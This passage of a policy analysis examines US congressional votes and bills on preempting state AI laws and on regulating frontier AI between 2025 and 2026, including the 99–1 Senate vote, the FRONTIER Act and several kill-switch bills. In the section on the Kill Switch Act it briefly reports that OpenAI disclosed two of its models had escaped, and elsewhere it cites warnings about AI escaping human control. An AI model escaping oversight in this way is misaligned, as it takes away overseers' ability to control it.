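The House Energy and Commerce Committee took up the ban on May 13 in a 26-hour markup. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the committee's senior Democrat, offered an amendment to remove the ban, which he called an "unprecedented giveaway to Big Tech", according to Privacy Daily's *House Commerce Passes AI Moratorium Text Despite Mounting State Opposition* (2025). The amendment failed 24–29.

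That was the clearest vote on the moratorium while its fate was still open, because members voted on it separately from the rest of the bill. But it may reflect party discipline more than opinions about AI. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Full Committee Markup* (2025) lists two other amendments to the same part of the bill, and both failed 24–29. Pallone's motion to stop for the night failed by the same vote.

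Supporters of the moratorium called for federal regulation of AI. Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the committee, said the country needed a national standard. He credited the moratorium to Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and members of the House's AI task force. Obernolte said Congress needed to get its "act together" and regulate AI in interstate commerce. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, replied that Congress had not enacted any of the task force's proposals because of industry lobbying, and that a moratorium would ensure more inaction.

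The full House never voted on the moratorium separately. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, proposed striking it, but the Rules Committee, which sets the terms of floor debate, rejected her proposal. The committee then voted 8–4 to send the bill to the floor under a closed rule, which prevents members from offering amendments, according to its *House Report 119-113*.

On May 22 the House passed the whole package 215–214, with one member voting present, according to MeriTalk, a government technology outlet. Members were also voting on tax cuts, health care and much else, so the one-vote margin does not show that the House was evenly divided on AI. Markey noted that the moratorium was nearly 300 pages into the bill. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for the package in May but by July was celebrating the moratorium's defeat.

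| Vote in 2025 | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| House Energy and Commerce Committee, May | Remove the moratorium | 24–29 |
| House Energy and Commerce Committee, May | Approve the part of the bill containing it | 29–24 |
| House floor, May 22 | Pass the whole package | 215–214 |
| Senate floor, July 1 | Remove the moratorium | 99–1 |

### The Cruz–Blackburn deal

Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was the moratorium's most important Republican opponent. Her state has a large music industry, and she had long campaigned for laws to protect children online. At the end of June, she and Cruz agreed on a compromise that would cut the moratorium from ten years to five and exempt some of the state laws she cared about.

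The exemption covered generally applicable laws, which do not single out AI. The text named laws on deceptive business practices, children's online safety, child sexual abuse material, and the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness. But the exemption protected these laws only if they dealt with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". A company could have argued in court that a state could not enforce a child-safety law against its chatbot because the burden was too heavy.

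The deal had no exemption for frontier safety laws. A state that took the money could not have enforced AI-specific requirements on design, documentation or civil liability, and these would have included the RAISE Act's safety protocols and deployment ban. By agreeing to this text, Blackburn showed she was willing, at least briefly, to give up state rules for frontier developers in return for protecting children and artists.

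The agreement collapsed on June 30. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*, Cantwell said it would give Meta and TikTok a "get out of jail free card" while parents and school districts were suing social media companies. The committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment* reports that a church media group and a writers' union also opposed it.

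Blackburn then withdrew her support. *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025) reproduces her statement, which said the language could let large technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She also said Congress should not block state laws until it had passed preemptive federal laws on children's safety and privacy, so she objected to the timing and terms of preemption rather than to preemption itself.

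Blackburn joined Cantwell in proposing to strike the moratorium entirely. Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, and Markey were also behind the amendment, according to Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025). The Congressional Record lists three more cosponsors: Democrats Amy Klobuchar and Andy Kim and Republican Lisa Murkowski.

### The overnight vote

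The Senate reached the moratorium during a "vote-a-rama", a long series of quick votes on amendments to a budget bill. The Record prints the debate under June 30 because the sitting ran past midnight. Cruz spoke first, telling senators that Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement" and that it "would have passed easily" if the other side had not backed out. He blamed its collapse on outside interests, including China, Democratic politicians in California and New York, and a teachers' union leader.

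Cruz then withdrew the compromise and suggested that the Senate adopt Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, because many of his colleagues would prefer not to vote on it. A voice vote would have removed the moratorium without recording any senator's position. The Senate used voice votes for at least two other amendments in the same stretch of debate, on unemployment benefits for millionaires and Medicaid payments for people who had died. The Senate recorded the 99–1 vote only because Blackburn asked for a roll call instead.

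All 47 members of the Democratic caucus and 52 of the 53 Republicans, including Cruz, voted yes. The votes just before and after, on drug prices and on wind and solar tax credits, both split 47–53 along party lines.

Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only no vote and did not speak in the short debate beforehand. He had already announced that he would oppose the whole bill, according to The Washington Times (2025), so loyalty to the package does not explain his vote. He may have supported the moratorium and seen no reason to hide it, but the vote alone does not establish this.

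### Why the moratorium's supporters voted to remove it

A senator who supports a proposal has little reason to vote for it once it is sure to lose. Suppose that keeping the moratorium is worth d to a senator, and that going on record for it costs c in criticism from parents, musicians and state officials. If π is the chance that this senator's vote decides the outcome, it makes sense to vote for keeping the moratorium only when

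πd > c.

If d were 10 and c were 1, for example, voting no would be worthwhile only if the senator had at least a 10% chance of casting the deciding vote. That is possible when a chamber is almost evenly split and a few members are undecided. But once Cruz had conceded, π was close to zero, so even a strong supporter of the moratorium gained almost nothing by voting no. The same was true of every other Republican who liked it, which is how a close contest could turn into a 99–1 vote within hours.

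Republican leaders also had good reason to drop the moratorium. With 53 seats and the vice president's tie-breaking vote, they could lose no more than three Republicans on final passage. Tillis and Rand Paul of Kentucky had already said they would vote no, so any two others could have defeated the bill. The leaders mainly wanted to extend tax cuts, and a fight over AI was not worth risking that.

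### How divided the Senate really was

A rough count gives 50 votes for removing the moratorium, from the 47 members of the Democratic caucus and the three Republicans who put their names to the amendment (Blackburn, Collins and Murkowski). The Markup (2025) describes Democrats as united against the moratorium. A tied vote defeats an amendment unless the vice president breaks the tie in its favour, which was unlikely because the White House wanted the moratorium. Opponents would therefore have needed at least one more Republican.

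They probably had a few more. The Markup attributes the defeat to "a handful of Republicans", and Axios (2025) reported that the moratorium had struggled to find enough support to stay in the bill. If a handful means between four and eight, 51 to 55 senators opposed the ten-year version and 45 to 49 supported it or would have accepted it. On this estimate, a vote held earlier, while the outcome was still in doubt, would have been close.

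Both ends of that range are uncertain. Republicans who kept quiet may have disliked the moratorium but tolerated it for the sake of the tax cuts, in which case the estimate overstates its real support. On the other hand, some opponents objected only to particular terms. Cruz's claim that the five-year version would have passed easily is hard to check, and he had an interest in making it. But it is plausible, since the compromise only had to win over a few Republicans and Blackburn had already agreed to it. If he was right, a majority of the Senate was prepared on June 29 to block many state AI laws for five years, two days before 99 senators voted against doing so.

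The House committee's vote is consistent with this. The committee voted 29–24 to keep the moratorium when the result mattered, and none of its Republicans voted with Pallone. The Senate differed mainly in that a few Republicans were willing to break with their party, and the majority was small enough that their votes could change the result.

### The reasons senators gave

Public statements by four opponents give some idea of what they thought was at stake. Blackburn, Cantwell, Markey and a Democrat whose June 26 floor speech is in the Congressional Record each gave several reasons.

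| Reason for opposing the moratorium | Senators who gave it, of four |
|---|---|
| Large technology companies would escape accountability | 4 |
| States should be free to act, especially while Congress does not | 4 |
| Children's safety | 3 |
| Consumer protection, including fraud, deepfakes and health care | 3 |
| Discrimination by automated systems | 2 |
| Threat to states' broadband money | 2 |
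| Artists' control over their voice and likeness | 1 |
| Catastrophic risk from frontier models | 0 |

Blackburn told the Senate that it had failed to pass bills on online privacy and digital impersonation, while states had acted to protect children and entertainers. Cantwell's examples were robocalls, deepfakes and driverless cars. Markey listed the most harms, including advertisements to teenage girls for dangerous weight-loss drugs, algorithms that deny medical care to elderly patients, and biased hiring tools. After the vote, he said Congress would not "sell out our kids and local communities" to enrich technology billionaires, according to The Seattle Medium.

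None of the four mentioned AI-assisted biological weapons, major cyberattacks or loss of control over AI, the dangers that SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act were written to address. The closest were general remarks by the June 26 speaker, who warned of "potentially dangerous tools", and by Markey, who worried about AI in the wrong hands. Gounardes, by contrast, had spent most of his short speech on catastrophic risk when New York's Senate passed the RAISE Act that month.

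Four senators are a small sample of the 99 who voted yes, and others may have raised frontier risk elsewhere. Campaign leaders also choose arguments that will win allies, and harm to children is easier to explain to voters than a hypothetical biological attack. But other Republicans' reported reasons also suggest that frontier risk was not their main concern. According to The Markup, they worried about deepfakes, jobs and the rights of states. Axios reported that some thought their states already had valuable AI rules, or objected to putting popular internet grants at risk.

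The Cruz–Blackburn text is stronger evidence than the speeches because negotiators had to decide which state laws to preserve. They explicitly protected laws covering children and performers but not laws on frontier AI safety.

### What a yes vote says about limits on developers

In the spatial model, a senator could vote to remove the moratorium without wanting stricter regulation. If the status quo, in which states can enforce their AI laws, is at 0 on a line from light to strict regulation and the moratorium is at −2, the cutpoint is the midpoint, −1. Every senator above it should vote to remove the moratorium. That includes a senator at 5 who wants frontier developers to need a licence, one at 0 who wants no new rules, and one at −0.5 who would like to repeal a few existing rules.

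A mild reporting bill at 1 would have a cutpoint of 0.5 against the same status quo, so the senators at 0 and −0.5 would vote against it. If all 99 senators who voted to remove the moratorium had ideal points at 0, they would have cast the same votes and then rejected every bill that added restraint. The vote therefore does not show that any of them wanted a new duty on developers.

Senators might also have been thinking about laws that states had yet to pass. Few states had frontier rules to protect at the time, since Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 and Hochul had not yet decided on the RAISE Act. If a senator expected states to move to 2 over the next decade, the choice was between −2 and 2, which raises the cutpoint to 0. A yes vote would then show that the senator did not want less regulation than existed in 2025, but it would not show that the senator wanted more.

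The single line also leaves out the question of who should regulate. Luz Rivas, for example, voted against SB 1047 in the California Assembly in 2024, and a year later in Congress she tried to save states' power to pass bills like it. Her positions are consistent if she disliked that bill but thought California should be able to decide. A conservative senator could likewise vote to protect Tennessee's laws on voice cloning without wanting California to regulate frontier developers.

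Someone who wanted strict rules could have supported a moratorium if they expected it to push Congress to write a strong national law. Cantwell thought Congress must set national standards, and called the House's language "probably too broad" when it first appeared. She and Guthrie agreed that a federal law was needed but disagreed about whether states should have to wait for one.

### A defeat for large companies and the White House

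A more favourable reading of the vote is that senators defied the moratorium's powerful supporters. According to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025), the moratorium was the top priority of Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies. Two White House technology advisers, David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, also backed it. PBS noted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained about possibly having to follow 50 different sets of state rules.

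Alexandra Reeve Givens, who leads the policy group Center for Democracy and Technology, said the vote reflected how unpopular unregulated AI was with voters and with legislators in both parties. She called the vote a "resounding rebuke" and urged congressional leaders to take AI harms seriously, in a statement quoted in *Senate votes 99-1 to remove AI moratorium from megabill* (Gross, 2025).

This reading fits the Republicans who caused the defeat. Blackburn abandoned a deal that the president had praised, and Collins and Murkowski joined her in challenging part of their party's most important bill. They acted while the moratorium could still have survived, so their opposition is evidence that they would stand up to technology companies on this issue. The votes of Republicans who voted yes after Cruz had given up are much weaker evidence.

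Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general also opposed the moratorium, according to the Senate Commerce Committee, and so did the conservative Heritage Foundation. Markey cited a letter against it from 260 state lawmakers, half of them Republicans. A Republican senator who opposed the moratorium was therefore siding with one part of the party against another, and could present the vote as a defence of states' rights. Senators would have much less political cover for supporting a federal licensing bill, because it would increase federal power and many of the same governors might oppose it.

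The other Republicans' votes do suggest how they saw public opinion. Cruz wanted a voice vote because his colleagues preferred not to take a public position, and when Blackburn forced them to, all but one opposed the moratorium. They evidently thought that a vote to shield AI companies from state laws would look bad to their constituents. In Mayhew's terms this was position taking, and almost every senator wanted to take a position against the companies. But it is much easier to avoid a vote that looks like a favour to an industry than to vote to regulate it.

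### Attempts to revive preemption

Republicans revived the idea of blocking state AI laws within months of the vote, which suggests that it did not reflect a settled view. In November 2025 they were again circulating language to preempt the enforcement of state AI laws, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). House leaders considered attaching the language to the annual defense authorization bill.

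As in June, supporters tried to attach preemption to a larger bill. Inside a defense bill, it could have passed without a vote of its own, and opponents might have had to vote against military policy to stop it. The defense bill that Congress passed in December did not include the language. Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that month instead.

A later committee vote on a bill with preemption language divided along party lines, much more like the House vote of May 2025 than the Senate's 99–1. In March 2026 the House Energy and Commerce Committee voted 28–24 to approve the KIDS Act, a package of online safety rules for children that included guardrails for AI chatbots. Every Democrat on the committee voted no, as Axios reported in *House GOP advances kids' online safety package*. One of their objections was the preemption language. The vote is only a partial test of views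 on preemption, because the bill was about children's safety rather than frontier models and Democrats had other complaints, but members of both parties were again voting on a bill that could pass.

By June 2026 the White House was offering to support the Kids Online Safety Act, the NO FAKES Act on digital impersonation, and federal age checks if Congress blocked state AI laws, according to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (Stan, 2026). Blackburn had named the first two bills in 2025 when she explained why Congress should not block state laws yet. Obernolte, who came up with the original moratorium, had meanwhile joined Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on a draft bill that would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

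## Federal frontier AI bills that stopped before a floor vote

The 99–1 vote left states free to regulate frontier developers, and members of Congress soon began to propose federal rules. At least seven proposals appeared between September 2025 and September 2026, not counting Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence. None had received a floor vote in either chamber by early December 2026.

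Three of these proposals went further than the state bills, which at most let an attorney general go to court. They would have let federal officials order a company to hold back or shut down a model. Because there were no roll calls, the evidence about what members of Congress wanted has to come from the proposals' texts, who stopped each one, and committee votes on milder bills.

| Proposal | Strictest duty or power | Who would be in charge | Where it stopped |
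|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), September 2025 | Federal testing of advanced models | Energy Department | Senate Commerce Committee |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Published safety plans and audits | Commerce Department | Draft for comment, replaced by the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), July 2026 | Emergency orders against a model | Commerce Department | No House floor vote |
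| AI Kill Switch Act, July 2026 | Emergency shutdown orders | Homeland Security Department | No House floor vote |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft, September 2026 | Power to block a release | Commerce Department | Stalled talks |
| AI Emergency Button Act, September 2026 | A shutdown mechanism in every advanced model | The developers themselves | Objection by Rand Paul |
| AI Safety Board bill, September 2026 | 45 days' access before release | A new board | Objection by Ted Cruz |

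Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

### Federal tests under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the earliest of the seven bills on September 29, 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53. The official record, U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), shows that the Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee. The bill would require the Energy Department to set up a programme to test advanced AI and evaluate the risk of serious incidents, including loss of control, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

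Under the bill, the Energy Department would examine the models themselves, while Illinois's auditors check whether a company followed its own safety plan. Developers would have to take part before deploying an advanced system, but they would not have to pass a test. The bill is therefore stricter than the Illinois audits but stops short of prior government approval, the fifth step on the scale of restraint.

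Hawley called his bill "pretty modest" in Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*, and said the country needed some way to track national security risks. He told Roll Call in September 2026 that the Trump administration was already doing some of the bill's testing informally, and that he wanted "a little more process around it". If he is right, the bill would change less than its text suggests, at least for companies that already cooperate.

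The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* has a senator from each party behind it, and its own sponsor calls it modest, but its page on the legislative tracker wtfvote.us lists the referral to the Commerce Committee as the latest action. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that by mid-September 2026 Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote. Ted Cruz, who chairs the committee, and John Thune, the Senate majority leader, were best placed to give them one, but both were working on a different bill.

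The Commerce Committee could agree on duties for AI companies. It unanimously approved a bill by Cruz, its chair, and Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, that would make companies offer "family accounts" through which parents can control their children's use of chatbots, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*. Cruz did not help write the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, so its failure to move is better evidence about his priorities than about how the committee would have voted.

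### From a 269-page draft to the FRONTIER Act

The most developed federal proposal came from the House. On June 4, 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, joined by Democrats Suhas Subramanyam and Scott Peters and Republicans Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin.

Like California's SB 53, its frontier rules required large developers to publish a safety framework. They used the same revenue threshold and defined catastrophic risk with the same casualty and damage figures. But the penalties were much higher, at up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call, compared with up to $1 million per violation under SB 53.

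The draft also contained much that was unrelated to restraint, including existing bipartisan bills on cybersecurity, education, fraud and the energy efficiency of data centres (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Combining bills can win votes from members who care about only one of them, but it also makes a yes vote harder to interpret, as with the tax bill that passed the House by one vote in 2025.

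The dispute was mostly about overriding state laws. The draft would block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years but let states regulate how people use or deploy them. Trahan's office said the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", with state attorneys general able to enforce the federal rules. Roll Call noted that the bill did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it, and DLA Piper concluded that the language could override all three state laws.

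Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called this a "generational mistake" that would turn the minimum set by current state laws into a maximum. His group ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but thought it protected too little to justify overriding the states. Industry and labour groups also opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

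LawAI, a legal research group, called the draft the best attempt yet at a federal framework for frontier AI but said Congress should not pass it as written. It said a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

The sponsors moved in roughly that direction. Seven weeks later Obernolte introduced the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act as H.R. 9925 (Restrepo, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, 2026). Its text is dated July 22 (U.S. Congress, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* describes the bill as the core of the June draft without the sections on the workforce, cybersecurity and research. The sponsors kept the transparency rules, independent audits and incident reporting, and added an emergency power.

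That power would let the Secretary of Commerce restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk until the risk had passed. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, sets out the procedure. A developer could ask for a fast administrative hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to the federal courts in Washington. Congress would receive a copy of every order. A developer that ignored an order could owe up to $10 million per violation per day, and a wilful violation would be a crime. Defying one order for 30 days could bring a penalty of up to $300 million, compared with $30 million for 30 days of violations under the June draft.

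An emergency order does not correspond exactly to any step on the scale. A developer could still train and release a model without approval, as it can under the first four steps, but an official could then stop the model without going to court first. The bill also barred other federal bodies from restricting a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. A member who feared improvised action by the White House or the military could support the bill for that reason alone.

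Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, announced a competing bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, at almost the same time. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. It would also let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action after consulting the Commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. According to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, the bill came days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped. Both bills would let the government stop a dangerous model, but they give that power to different departments. Because the FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only one, Congress could hardly pass both unchanged.

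Neither bill reached the House floor. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the eleven AI bills House committees approved over the summer had received a floor vote by September 17. Two days earlier, Speaker Mike Johnson, whose leadership team controls the floor schedule, had said that AI companies "can self-police, they can self-regulate". The Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, cited Trahan's work as an example of his party's work on AI. A leader who thinks companies can regulate themselves has little reason to schedule a vote on a regulatory bill that might pass, so the lack of a vote is weak evidence of how other House members would have voted.

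### Why preemption can reverse a vote

A House vote on either of the Obernolte–Trahan texts would have been hard to interpret, because a federal bill that overrides state laws can either add restraint or remove it. For example, on a scale where higher numbers mean stricter regulation, suppose the strictest state law, which developers follow nationwide, is at 2 and the federal bill is at 3. Members who expect state law to stay the same are choosing between 2 and 3, so those who prefer a level above the midpoint of 2.5 should vote yes.

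Now suppose members expect a state to reach 5 within the three years that preemption would last. The choice is then between 3 and 5, so the cutpoint rises to 4 and members below it now vote yes. A member at 4.5, who wants strict rules, votes yes in the first case and no in this one. A member at 1, who wants light rules, does the opposite. The members most and least willing to restrain developers could therefore both vote no on the same roll call, if they expect different laws from California, New York and Illinois.

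According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the FRONTIER Act's preemption covered three specific functions instead of all regulation of AI development, but would still have stopped states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers over catastrophic risks, such as the audit duty Illinois added.

House proposals in November 2026 dealt with the problem differently, by keeping state laws stronger than the federal standard. Under such a rule, if a federal bill at 3 passes while a state is at 5, developers in that state stay at 5. The member at 4.5 no longer has a reason to vote no, so a vote on such a bill would be much better evidence of lawmakers' willingness to restrain AI. The bill would probably also lose the votes of members who support federal rules mainly to replace state ones.

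### What the Science Committee's 29–0 vote covered

The only recorded committee vote on a bill specifically about frontier risks took place on June 25, 2026, when the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee approved H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, 29–0. Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, introduced the bill with Obernolte.

The bill would give a permanent legal basis to a federal centre for AI testing that began as the US AI Safety Institute. The centre, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, would measure the risks of frontier systems, help companies and agencies exchange information, and work with similar institutes abroad. *Rep. Foushee-led Generative AI Labeling, Frontier AI Safety, and Data Center Measures* (2026), from Rep. Foushee's office, lists these tasks and no duties for developers. The bill would not require companies to publish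 a plan, report an incident or submit a model.

H.R. 9363 therefore falls below the first step of the scale. Someone who opposes every duty in the state laws could still vote for better measurement, just as California's Republican senators could vote for SB 53 when it was about public computing and whistleblowers. The vote does show that no one on the committee was willing to oppose, on the record, federal work on frontier risks that some might have dismissed as science fiction a few years earlier.

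H.R. 9363 also drew fewer votes than other bills that day. The committee approved a bill on labelling AI-generated content 35–0 and one on measuring data centres' energy use 34–1, so at least six of the members who voted on each of those bills did not vote on H.R. 9363. They may just have left the room, but if they were avoiding the subject, they did so even though the bill would have required nothing of companies.

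Amendments could have been a better test, because a member can try to add a duty to a bill that has none. The House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills* lists every amendment, and its totals show that the committee put little to a recorded vote.

| Amendments, June 2026 | Adopted by voice vote | Withdrawn | Defeated on a recorded vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9363 (frontier testing centre) | 4 | 4 | 0 |
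| The nine other AI bills | 15 | 5 | 2 |

One adopted amendment to H.R. 9363 added research on explaining how frontier systems reach their outputs. Foushee withdrew an amendment that would have added assessments of AI's safety for children. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat and an opponent of SB 1047 in 2024, also withdrew one, and Obernolte withdrew two. Members often withdraw an amendment because they expect it to lose or because the chair has promised to work on it later, and a withdrawn amendment leaves no record of who would have supported it.

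Both amendments that lost on recorded votes were to a bill on AI education at the National Science Foundation. One of them, Foushee's, would have expanded the foundation's capacity for AI research and tried to broaden participation in that research. So lawmakers at the June meeting did not vote on whether to require anything of frontier developers.

### A Senate draft with a power to block models

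The most serious effort in the Senate was a bill that Thune and Cruz were negotiating with Amy Klobuchar, the Minnesota Democrat. It built on AI legislation that Thune and Klobuchar had moved through committee in the previous Congress. The bill was still unpublished in mid-September, so descriptions of it come from aides and lobbyists.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft Senate bill that would create a "duty of care" requiring developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The rules would cover only the most capable models, such as those of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The draft would also override state AI laws.

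Under the Senate draft, the Commerce secretary could ask a developer for proof that it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). This resembles SB 1047's "reasonable care" standard, but the government could act first and the company would have to sue. This power falls somewhere between the fourth and fifth steps, depending on how freely officials could use it.

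Cruz's involvement in talks over a federal power to stop a release was surprising, because a year earlier he had led the attempt to stop states from enforcing their AI laws. Either he and Thune had become more willing to restrain developers, or they were prepared to accept some restraint in return for preemption. The negotiations fit both explanations, since the draft offered each side something it wanted.

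Events that month also gave senators a reason to act publicly. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had resigned, warning that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. AI stocks then fell worldwide after leaders of several of the largest companies called for slower development, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

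Even so, the talks lost momentum within a week. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week. By September 15, Thune was telling reporters "we'll see" whether it got any traction. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, did not expect a vote, citing the short time available and other priorities. A day later, the window for action before the midterm elections was "essentially shut", according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

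By the end of the month, Cruz and Klobuchar both said the talks were at a standstill and the committee would not act before the election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said he was frustrated and that, without an agreement, any committee meeting on the bill would have to wait for the "lame duck", the weeks between the election and the new Congress. He had already cancelled one meeting before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety.

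### Restraint, preemption and jurisdiction in the talks

Three kinds of disagreement ran through the negotiations, and only one of them was directly about how far to restrain developers.

There is fairly good evidence that lawmakers disagreed about restraining AI. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, attributed the trouble to differences over how far safety legislation should go. The negotiators had not agreed how much power to give the government to block a model. Klobuchar insisted that any deal require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. Republicans outside the talks leaned towards leaving more to the companies. Thom Tillis, who had cast the only vote for the moratorium in 2025, rejected Trump's description of AI risk as a "hoax". But he told Roll Call that the industry should first work out how to regulate itself,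 after which Congress could "codify some of" the results.

Preemption was a separate obstacle. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak. She also wanted independent testing and "real safeguards", so a stricter federal bill might have made preemption acceptable to her. A senator who thinks states should always be free to go further would reject preemption under any federal standard. Democrats objected to preemption publicly, but we can't tell from their statements how many would have accepted it on some terms.

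Disputes over jurisdiction, meaning which committee writes the rules and which agency enforces them, are harder to trace. Cantwell was not taking part in the talks in September, although the bill would go through the committee where she is the top Democrat. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that in October she published her own framework for catastrophic AI risks, on the same day a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. Her framework may have reflected a wish for stricter rules, her exclusion from the talks, or both.

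The bills also put four different bodies in charge: the Energy, Commerce and Homeland Security departments and a new safety board. Trahan argued for the Commerce Department because its work would be "out in the open" rather than buried inside the national security agencies. Her argument was about secrecy more than strictness. Two members who want identical limits on developers could still vote against each other's bills because they disagree about which body should be in charge.

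Stan reports that the main fight in the Senate talks was over who would run the safety tests. This dispute is hard to classify, because it was about jurisdiction if the choice was between two government laboratories, but about restraint if the alternative was the developer's own staff. Klobuchar's demand for government experts suggests that at least part of the fight was about restraint. Disagreement over restraint seems to have been the largest obstacle in September, with preemption making a compromise harder. White House opposition and the election calendar gave Republican leaders further reasons not to hurry.

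### Two requests for unanimous consent

While the negotiators talked, other senators tried the quicker route of unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill without a roll call if no senator objects. Senators use it for uncontroversial business, but a member can request it for any bill, and an opponent must speak up to block it.

John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate on September 16 to pass the AI Emergency Button Act. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, had reported the day before that he would introduce it that Wednesday, so no committee had examined it. The bill would require any company selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a way to shut it down. Kennedy said AI systems that improve themselves could, in the worst case, escape effective human control.

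The requirement in Kennedy's bill is close to the shutdown duty in SB 1047. His bill was milder than the Lieu–Moran bill because it left the decision to use the switch with the companies, whereas Lieu–Moran would let Homeland Security order a shutdown. Headlines called both "kill switch" bills.

Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected that Congress should understand the technology better before imposing broad requirements, and that an open-ended mandate could reach search engines and medical software, according to Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into programs that analyse prescriptions. A tighter definition of "advanced" might have met part of this objection, but Paul did not propose one. He offered a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligent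 AI, and Kennedy refused because another study could cause further delay. Touchberry (2026), in *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*, called the bill's failure the latest case of Congress trying and failing to advance AI legislation.

Later that month Democrats requested unanimous consent for a stricter bill, but Cruz objected. The bill would create an AI Safety Board with access to advanced models for 45 days before their release. Access is weaker than a power of approval, but it would keep companies from releasing models entirely on their own schedule, which brings the bill near the fifth step.

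Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, promised to keep pushing the measure (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Two of his other bills, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the tax agency, passed the Senate at about the same time, so Republicans were evidently not blocking all his legislation. Cruz had reason to object beyond any dislike of the bill, because he was writing a competing one and his committee would lose its say if the Senate passed Warner's without a hearing.

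### What one objection shows about the other 99 senators

A single senator's objection blocks a unanimous consent request, so a blocked request doesn't show how many other senators supported the bill. Paul was the only senator reported as objecting to Kennedy's bill, and his objection was enough to stop it.

The arithmetic makes failure likely even for popular bills. Suppose each of the 100 senators independently has a probability p of objecting. The chance that at least one of them does is

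1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰.

If each of the 100 senators independently had a 1% chance of objecting, a request for unanimous consent would fail 63% of the time. At 5%, it would fail more than 99% of the time. Senators don't decide independently, since they talk to each other and party leaders check for objections in advance. Still, a bill that would win a roll call 95–5 has almost no chance of passing by unanimous consent unless all five opponents choose not to object.

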